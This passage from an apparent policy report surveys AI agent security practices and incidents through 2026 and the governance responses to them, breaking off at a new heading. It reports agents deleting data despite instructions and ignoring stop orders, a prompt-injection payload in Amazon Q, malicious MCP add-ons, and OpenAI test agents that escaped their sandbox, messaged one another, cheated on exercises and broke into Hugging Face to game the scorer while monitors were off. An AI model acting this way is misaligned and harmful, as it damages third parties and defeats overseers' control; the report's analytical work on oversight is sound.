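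A sandbox is an isolated computer, or part of one, with little access to the network or to other data. A destructive command that an agent runs there damages only the sandbox. Some sandboxes are stronger than others. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that the agent maker Cognition recommends virtual machines, which each run their own operating system, over containers, which share the core of a single operating system.

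Human approval means that the agent must ask a person before it does something risky, such as deleting data or making a payment. Dayos, a business software company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake could do. Its agent handles the simplest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. People who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, so IMDA also suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

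Activity logs record what the agent did, so someone can reconstruct a mistake or an attack. They are less useful if an attacker acts through the agent's account, because the log then shows a trusted agent doing things it was allowed to do.

Agent identity means giving each agent its own credentials, linked to a responsible person or department, instead of a shared password. A shop could then tell which agent paid a refund and block only that agent. Like a software signature, an identity shows who acted but not whether the action was right.

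Finally, developers can test an agent before release, including by asking it to do forbidden things and checking that the restrictions hold. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for ordinary software.

Most of these practices come from conventional computer security. NIST asked companies and researchers about agent security in early 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) reports wide agreement that the old principles still apply but need adapting.

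### Deleted data and hijacked tools

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs programs. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to change nothing for the time being. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told him he could not restore the data, but that he then restored it.

Lemkin complained publicly on 18 July. Within days, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said would prevent such deletions "categorically" (The Stack). It also improved its restore function and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. The software writer Vanlightly describes a second case from the same weeks, in which Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent, deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

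Also that July, someone inserted a malicious prompt into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The prompt told the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. This was an ordinary supply chain attack, except that part of the payload was written in English. Amazon replaced the release and said that no customer's resources had been affected.

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to keep AI systems acting as people intend. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to her email and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval. Security Boulevard's *Meta’s AI Safety Chief Couldn’t Stop Her Own Agent* explains that her inbox was too large for the amount of text the model could handle at once, so the software condensed the earlier conversation and her instruction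 was lost. The agent kept deleting emails despite her orders to stop, until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

Yue called this a rookie mistake. Security Boulevard instead blamed a design in which the safety rule existed only in the conversation. That explanation is more useful, since even an expert had relied on such a rule. A program that blocked deletions until she pressed a button would have worked whether or not the model followed the rule. IMDA recommended this kind of control for OpenClaw in May, warning that agents may bypass or "forget" limits set in a prompt.

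Attackers also used agents as tools. In August 2025, a malicious version of Nx, a tool for building software, used the AI coding assistants on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. In late February 2026, a bot running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attacked seven open-source projects. It broke into Trivy, a security scanner, and deleted all 178 of its releases. Other attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy a month later. At another project, the bot tried to replace an AI code reviewer's instructions with malicious ones, and the reviewer caught the change in 82 seconds.

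### Written: frameworks and guidance

AI developers wrote the oldest documents. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind a similar framework in May 2024. These frameworks list dangerous abilities that a future model might have, such as helping someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Each developer promises to test for these abilities and add safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold. The developers based the frameworks on forecasts, since no model had caused harm of this kind. The frameworks mainly cover what a model can do, and much less how a customer should restrict an agent, such as one that reads email.

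OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common security flaws in websites, began publishing guidance on agents in February 2025 and released a list of their ten main risks on 9 December. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the entries as a response to earlier incidents. It uses the Replit deletion as its example of "rogue agents" and the Amazon Q incident as its example of "tool misuse". Other listed risks include hijacked goals, abused credentials and flaws in an agent's supply chain.

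OWASP's list is the clearest case of agent guidance shaped by incidents, but OWASP had already been working on agents for five months when Replit's agent deleted the database, and several of the list's examples had no known victims. In EchoLeak, researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known attack used it. OWASP says that Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA refer to its earlier guidance on agents in their own documents or products.

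The US government gave a different reason for its work. On 8 January, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The notice mentions no accident, but warns that insecure agents may "curb adoption of the latest AI innovations" and that security flaws may later lead to catastrophic harm. The center also asked how widely developers follow existing guidelines. On 17 February it started a programme of industry-led standards, again to give people the confidence to use agents (NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). By the end of June it had published a summary of the replies to its request, but apparently no finished standard.

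Singapore announced its governance framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) justifies the framework by pointing to agents' new abilities and cites no incident. The May 2026 revision adds advice on OpenClaw, so a popular product shaped that part. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

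The six security agencies published their guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA 2026). It is the most cautious of these documents and advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It relies mostly on invented scenarios, although real cases were available by then. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until standards mature.

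### Required: three laws about models

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act can all apply to agents, but were written mainly with models and particular uses in mind.

The AI Act became law in 2024 and has no separate rules for agents, but two sets of its rules apply to them. The first requires companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until August 2026. Under the second, agents put to "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, will need automatic logs and human oversight, which are two of the six practices. Amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

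Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework, which had been voluntary. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, for example if they lose control of a model and someone is injured.

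SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The losses of Lemkin's database and Yue's emails fell far below those thresholds. It also doesn't cover most companies that build an agent on someone else's model.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it does not take effect until January 2027.

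No incident involving an agent prompted any of the three laws. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators developed its rules on general-purpose models largely after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After vetoing a stricter bill, California's governor commissioned an expert report on risks that might arise, and SB 53 drew on that report.

| Document | Date | What prompted it | Status in June 2026 |
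|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | From September 2023 | Forecasts | Voluntary, except for large developers under SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Forecasts, and the launch of ChatGPT | Partly in force |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | Forecasts | In force |
| OWASP's list | December 2025 | Incidents and researchers' demonstrations | Voluntary |
| RAISE Act | December 2025 | Forecasts | Not yet in force |
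| NIST's work on agents | From January 2026 | Forecasts, and the wish to speed up adoption | Voluntary |
| Singapore's framework | January 2026 | Agents' new abilities; OpenClaw for part of the May version | Voluntary |
| Guidance from six security agencies | May 2026 | Forecasts | Voluntary |

People wrote most of the norms for agents in anticipation of harm, whereas package registries usually pointed to a recent attack when they introduced a rule. The stated reasons for the agent norms may be incomplete, since officials writing in 2026 had certainly heard of Replit and OpenClaw. The only agent norms that had become law by June 2026 dealt with testing, publishing and reporting by model developers. None of these laws required an ordinary business to run its agent in a sandbox or limit its permissions.

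### Followed: the AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on practice. It covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025, selected from 95 candidates. They include 12 chat products such as Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, 5 agents that operate a browser, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents. For each one, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information in public documents.

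| Practice | What public documents showed for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Limited permissions | 8 consumer agents restrict what their tools can do |
| Isolated environment | 9 use a sandbox or virtual machine |
| Human approval | 3 ask before sensitive operations such as editing files; 4 ask only at high-risk steps such as payments |
| Activity logs | 10 show detailed records of their actions and 6 show summaries |
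| Agent identity | 7 publish details by which websites can recognise them; 1 signs its requests cryptographically |
| Testing | 5 disclose results of internal safety tests; 3 have documented tests by outsiders |

These figures are minimums because they count only what companies disclose, and a company may isolate its agent without describing how. The researchers did not test the products, and only four companies replied with substantive comments when asked to check their entries. The business platforms also leave many safeguards to their customers, and nobody has counted what those customers choose. The index excludes agents that AI companies use only internally, and even less is public about those.

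Missing documentation cannot explain some of the findings. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser instead of identifying themselves as agents. The browser agents Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet give users no easy way to intervene once a task has started. Four of the 30 agents run on their own with no documented way to stop them.

The index also shows a gap between the developers' frameworks and everyday practice. Fifteen of the 30 agents come with a reference to a safety framework, but only four have a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Claude Code was the only product with public information on all eight safety topics, while Manus and the agent from the Chinese company Moonshot had information on one each. Claude Code was also among the eight agents with known incidents or security concerns, but this may only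 mean that more people look for flaws in it, as with well-run open-source projects.

The evidence on companies that use agents is weaker. According to a 2026 Gravitee report quoted by Security Boulevard, 88% of organisations had confirmed or suspected a security incident involving agents. Only 14.4% deployed agents with full security approval, and more than half of the agents ran without oversight or logging. The 88% includes incidents that were only suspected, and Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if customers are worried. But the low approval figure is consistent with the index.

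### Did agent add-ons repeat the history of npm?

Agents get many of their abilities from add-ons written by outsiders. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting an agent to a tool or online service through a small program called an MCP server. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support it. Skills, another kind of add-on, are packages of written instructions and scripts. Users find MCP servers and skills in online marketplaces.

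*We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*, by two security specialists (Badlani and Bansal, 2026), argues that MCP marketplaces repeated the mistake of early package registries by letting anyone publish anything. Its best evidence is an April 2026 experiment in which the security company OX submitted a malicious test entry to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it without review. Badlani and Bansal compare this to npm in about 2011 and write that the agent ecosystem has none of the controls that registries have since introduced.

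Attackers were already distributing malicious tools for agents. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that an MCP server called postmark-mcp was secretly copying every email its users' agents sent. Its first 15 versions had been harmless. The 2019 attack on the Agama wallet used a similar tactic. In early February 2026 Koi checked 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, and found that 341 were malicious. Most tried to install password-stealing software.

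ClawHub responded within days by letting users report suspicious skills and, from 7 February, scanning every skill for malware. In June, a security firm showed the limits of scanning with a harmless fake skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and reportedly reached about 26,000 agents. The skill loaded its main instructions from an outside web page, which the firm could change after the scan. Similarly, the event-stream attacker had exploited a difference between the code people could read and the code npm delivered.

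The comparison with early npm is right that anyone can publish, but "none" is an exaggeration. Developers distribute many MCP servers, including postmark-mcp, as ordinary npm or PyPI packages, so those registries' rules on logins and tokens apply to them. The official MCP registry, which opened in September 2025, also checks that a publisher controls the name it uses. npm still lets anyone publish without prior human review. Over the years it has mostly added better protection for existing accounts, which doesn't stop a newcomer from publishing a malicious add-on under their own name.

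MCP was also only 19 months old in June 2026, while npm had been running for seven years before it offered two-factor login. The marketplaces added controls at least as quickly as npm had, but their operators could have copied the ones npm had to develop after attacks.

Badlani and Bansal also argue that a malicious add-on is more dangerous than a malicious package because it inherits the agent's access to email, files and company systems. That depends on the agent's permissions, and a package that runs a script during installation can often read everything on a developer's computer, as the npm worms did. A clearer difference is that an add-on can do harm without containing any malicious code. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that a tool can send instructions back to the model, and that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A signature or provenance record on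 an add-on does not cover text the add-on fetches while the agent is working.

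## What followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In most of the agent accidents of 2025 and early 2026, a single user lost some data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Within weeks, OpenAI changed how it trains and tests models. Seventy days after the break-in, six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. On the same day, a senator blocked a bill that would have set binding rules.

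### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym, some of which may have no solution. To see the models' full ability, it left off many of the safeguards it applies for customers. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, played a smaller part.

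By 8 July, agents stuck on hard exercises had begun leaving messages for one another and had found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, to examine the agents' records. The two organisations found that 1,200 agents had sent about 70,000 messages and that 700 of these agents had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

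In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been seeking the solutions to the exercises. Later investigations found that most of the agents had already obtained an answer by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept the answer as honest. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked for honesty in the way they expected, so the attack did not affect their scores.

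The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took private data, which OpenAI calls limited. OpenAI's summary mentions full control of one server, but its timeline lists administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Agents also used accounts on four other online services and gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. According to Fortune (2026), one of its engineers noticed that the intruder had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The agents therefore did far less damage than their access would have allowed.

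Hugging Face detected the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 21 July the company said publicly that the intruders were its own models.

OpenAI could have known about the problem earlier, because in late May one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet when it should not have. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how much this mattered, and the tests resumed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September report in *The New York Times* that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

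OpenAI also already had a tool that might have caught the agents. It used automated monitors to read its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT, which the tests did not include, made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same exercises. Both figures probably overstate how much these safeguards would have helped, because OpenAI produced them after the incident and had improved the monitors using what it learned from it.

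### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta disclosed a similar testing incident in August. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the SEC and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

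Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI's admission may have prompted other developers to review their own past tests, but the only evidence for this here is the timing. The additional cases make it harder to say what caused the later government responses, because by late September officials were reacting to a summer of such reports.

### The responses in order

The lags below are counted from 21 July, when the public learned that the attack came from a developer's own test. Counting from Hugging Face's announcement would add five days to each.

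| Date | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | 0 | OpenAI announces its first new controls |
| 26 August 2026 | 36 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports, and OpenAI sets out its plan of action |
| By 17 September 2026 | 58 | The Senate blocks Senator Kennedy's bill |
| 29 September 2026 | 70 | Senator Cruz blocks Senator Warner's bill; six companies sign the White House accord |
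| 3 December 2026 | 135 | The White House announces deadlines for the accord |
| 31 December 2026 | 163 | Companies are due to have a safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for controls |
| 31 January 2027 | 194 | Companies are due to have minimum standards for their controls |

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first restricted its own research systems, accepting that this would slow its work. It also deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it.

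OpenAI was slower to explain itself. AI executives demanded details, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July. The next day the company promised a technical report but gave no date (Fortune (2026)). The 37-page report came 33 days later, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own the same day.

The outside investigators covered only 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the signs missed in May and June. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also leaves out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how strongly the task pushed the agents towards breaking in. But METR and Redwood received about 1,300 agent records, including the raw reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent for independent investigations.

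The plan of action has several parts:

- OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. For models in its more powerful Astra class, the rule covers all use with tools.
- Serious alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
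- Sandboxes for risky work are to be more isolated from one another and from the internet.
- In training, OpenAI rewards models for stopping or asking for help when a task turns out to be broken or impossible. It is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. As of 26 August, it was slowly restarting some of this work under the new controls, but its largest planned run was still on hold. A pause sets a company back more than a promise does, so it is better evidence that OpenAI took the incident seriously, although only OpenAI knows how much it gave up.

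OpenAI describes its new safeguards as a response to the incident "and, separately, the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model", so it might have adopted some of them anyway. It was already using chain-of-thought monitoring before July. The changes that fit the attack most closely, such as monitoring internal tests and teaching agents to distrust one another's instructions, are the most likely to have resulted from it.

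### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. The first is internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. These controls should also stop models from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls are working. Third, an outside auditor assesses them independently. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from the other layers and makes sure that problems are fixed.

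The internal team addresses OpenAI's failure most directly. OpenAI had monitors, but none were running on the ExploitGym tests. A team responsible for checking where the monitors ran could have noticed this. An outside auditor might have too, if the audit covered internal tests.

The accord had no dates at first. The White House published a timetable after officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do by 31 December: form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January. The wording on boards is softer, with companies saying they "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the January date, according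 to the statement Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The accord's wording on hacking is the best evidence that the summer's incidents shaped it. Mascellino connects that wording to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The voluntary approach predates the incidents. On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to their models, after his officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30 (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)). Ten days later, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described a policy that relied on cooperation and put cybersecurity ahead of wider AI safety.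 So the incidents seem to have changed what the administration asked companies to do, but not its reluctance to compel them.

The accord came less than half as long after the Hugging Face incident as the 150 days between SolarWinds and Executive Order 14028. But the executive order began a process meant to bind sellers, and the accord does not bind them.

### Is a voluntary accord enough?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When asked why the public should trust them, he said they were "outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump,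 wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord took little time, and companies can adjust their controls as the technology changes. These are better arguments for it than the signatories' character. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, wanted the industry to work out first which rules it could accept, perhaps leading to certification like that for quality management. The accord leaves room for later legislation, as its signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. Supporters of a lighter approach add that heavy rules could slow American companies in their competition with China.

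Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, doubted that companies nearing "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) would put safety ahead of their share price. His worry is reasonable given the sums involved. In the same week, Anthropic's leaked prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would delay its IPO until the company could "make confident safety decisions". That is some evidence against Schatz's view, though Altman can reverse the decision at any time.

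A *Newsweek* commentary listed by Newsroom America argued that morality was a poor way to regulate advanced AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a signatory of the accord, told reporters that it was only "a start".

The critics have the stronger case on enforcement. The companies hire their own auditors and write their own minimum standards, and the accord does not legally require them to do either. A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. This may be enough while the White House is paying attention, but the software attestation form and the Cyber Safety Review Board both had a firmer legal basis than the accord, and both disappeared when a new administration lost interest in them.

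The accord also covers only six companies. Amazon did not sign it, though its founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch that day. The Chinese developers whose models anyone can download did not sign it either. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### Two blocked bills

In September, Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner both tried to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects.

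Kennedy, a Republican, acted first with his AI Emergency Button Act, which news reports called a "kill switch" bill. The Senate had blocked it by 17 September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate on 29 September to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

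Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating in haste. Neither bill came to a vote, so the outcome does not show how many senators opposed them. Warner said nobody he had talked to in either party thought the Senate could leave the matter alone.

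Sen. Mark Warner did not get the idea of compulsory testing from the incident. He presented an earlier bill, the Secure AI Development Act, on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so his staff must have drafted it before they could have known of OpenAI's role. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) does not mention the attack. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had introduced a bill for compulsory testing in September 2025, with fines of at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)).

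Warner's demands did change between July and September, however.

| | July bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | 21 days | 45 days |
| Who gets access | National Security Agency | AI Safety Board |
| Reporting safety incidents | Voluntary | Compulsory |

The details of the July bill come partly from PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The summer's incidents appear to have toughened at least one part of that proposal by prompting the change to compulsory reporting. They also appear to have made its supporters press for it more urgently. Andy Kim, another Democrat, cited the companies' recent disclosures when he spoke for the September bill. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported new calls for curbs on AI within two days of OpenAI's admission.

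Cruz was open to some binding rules and was working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. A mid-September draft by Senate negotiators would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

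Congress also had little time to act because members were about to leave for the campaign. Some House Democrats wanted to postpone the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing his bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The same effort included bills from Senator Markey and, in November, a bipartisan group to create new boards to investigate AI incidents.

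### States, Europe and standards bodies

The main rules relevant to this kind of incident followed timetables set before July. The European Commission's power to fine model developers under the AI Act began within weeks of the break-in, on a date legislators had fixed long before. New York's RAISE Act and NIST's work on standards for agents also predate the incident.

Britain contributed mostly through testing. Its government-run AI Security Institute had found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complex cyberattacks, and OpenAI cited the finding in its first account of the incident. British government testers also reported a case involving Claude, separate from Anthropic's four.

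California's SB 53 is the most relevant of these laws, because the safety frameworks it requires must cover a developer's internal use of its models. The law's requirement to report a loss of control probably did not apply, since nobody seems to have been injured. But if OpenAI writes its new monitoring rules into its framework, California could enforce them. A federal law that overrode state rules, like the one in the Senate draft, might prevent that.

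### Written, required and followed after July

In the four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, OpenAI published its lessons and new internal rules, and six competitors signed the accord, which included outside audits and board oversight. Several of these practices were more specific than anything in the 2025 frameworks. One was a 30-minute limit for dealing with a severe alert, which an auditor can test.

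By 6 December, none of the American responses described here had created a new legal duty for developers. The accord was still voluntary, and both Senate bills were blocked. OpenAI's rules bind its own staff, who answer to the executives who wrote those rules.

OpenAI followed some of what it wrote. It paused training, withdrew the model responsible and let outsiders read the agents' reasoning. No law appears to have required any of this. For the other five companies, the accord's first deadline is still ahead. By the end of January, it should be clear whether each has named an auditor and written its minimum standards. It will take longer to learn whether those auditors are allowed to examine internal tests, where the Hugging Face attack began.

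## How far does the comparison with AI agents carry?

The White House had a voluntary accord 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but Congress had passed no AI safety law by early December. Political scientists have asked for decades why some disasters change policy and others do not. Their answers fit the software incidents fairly well and help explain why the events of July 2026 have led to voluntary commitments instead of law.

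### Why some disasters change policy

The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy, and in 1984 he published an account of how issues reach the top of the agenda. He argued that policy changes when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the politics are favourable, perhaps because a new president has taken office. These three conditions usually develop separately, so experts may refine a proposal for years while officials are busy with something else.

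When all of them come together, a "policy window" opens, usually for a short time. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes how advocates then hurry to attach an existing proposal to the new problem, while opponents try to slow things down until the alarm has passed and people start to ask what the proposal would cost.

Thomas Birkland has studied focusing events, sudden disasters that can create an opportunity for policy change, since the 1990s. He counts an event as a potential focusing event if it is rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Such an event matters most where an organised group has a proposal ready. He found in earlier work that earthquakes had more effect on Congress than hurricanes did, because scientists and engineers had long campaigned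 together for earthquake research and safer buildings, while no comparable group campaigned about hurricanes.

Proposals adopted after a major incident can predate it by years. Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and according to Birkland, the political right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks did not report until 2004. The government likewise wrote Executive Order 14028 before any public review of SolarWinds. The order created a board to conduct that review, but the board never did so.

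Lawmakers also choose remedies they have the power to impose. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, parents and much else. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, both of which it could legislate.

### Six incidents compared

| Incident | Who was harmed | Was a text ready? | Who could impose it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
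| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies in Ukraine and worldwide, about $10 billion | A technical specification for safer updates (TUF), but no proposed rule | Washington, but only for its own suppliers | Sanctions and criminal charges |
| event-stream, 2018 | Users of one bitcoin wallet, losses unknown | No | npm | No rule on handovers |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Nine federal agencies and about 100 companies | Yes: the SSDF and the SBOM documents | The president, through federal purchasing | An executive order, then a compulsory form, withdrawn in 2026 |
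| Log4Shell, 2021 | Organisations worldwide that used Log4j | Partly: the SBOM documents | Nobody, over volunteer maintainers | A partly funded plan |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | npm maintainers and users | Yes: trusted publishing and stricter login | GitHub | Limits on tokens within 52 days |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | One company, limited private data | Yes: several bills, and OpenAI's own monitoring tools | Congress, or each developer for itself | New rules inside OpenAI and a voluntary accord |

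SolarWinds and Shai-Hulud are the two cases that led to new binding rules. In both, much of the rules' text already existed, and one organisation could impose it without anyone else's agreement. npm had the same power after event-stream, but it could not decide how a rule on package handovers should work. NotPetya did by far the most measurable damage but led to no rules for software suppliers. Simon MacDougall, a privacy specialist quoted in *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), said a few weeks before the Hugging Face incident that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation".

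Many proposals followed the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports that members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The FRONTIER Act includes independent audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors had released a broader draft in June. In Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, the campaign group Public Citizen also asked for compulsory incident reports and independent safety evaluations.

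These proposals lacked someone who could impose them alone. A bill needs majorities in both chambers, and the administration, which could have acted faster, preferred voluntary commitments. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were present, but the political conditions for adopting them were missing.

The table also fits a simpler explanation: organisations make rules when they or their users get hurt. Federal agencies were victims of SolarWinds, and Shai-Hulud spread through GitHub's own registry. Event-stream is weak evidence against this, because it was on npm too. So is the government's choice of an accord in the summer of 2026, even though OpenAI's agents had reportedly accessed data from two federal agencies. Six cases are too few to decide between the explanations, especially as it is easy to call a text "ready" once officials have used it.

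It is also early to judge the July Hugging Face incident. Birkland writes that nobody can know how much an event focused attention until its effects appear, and he has usually looked for those effects over two years. For this incident, that period ends in July 2028.

### The debate over warning shots

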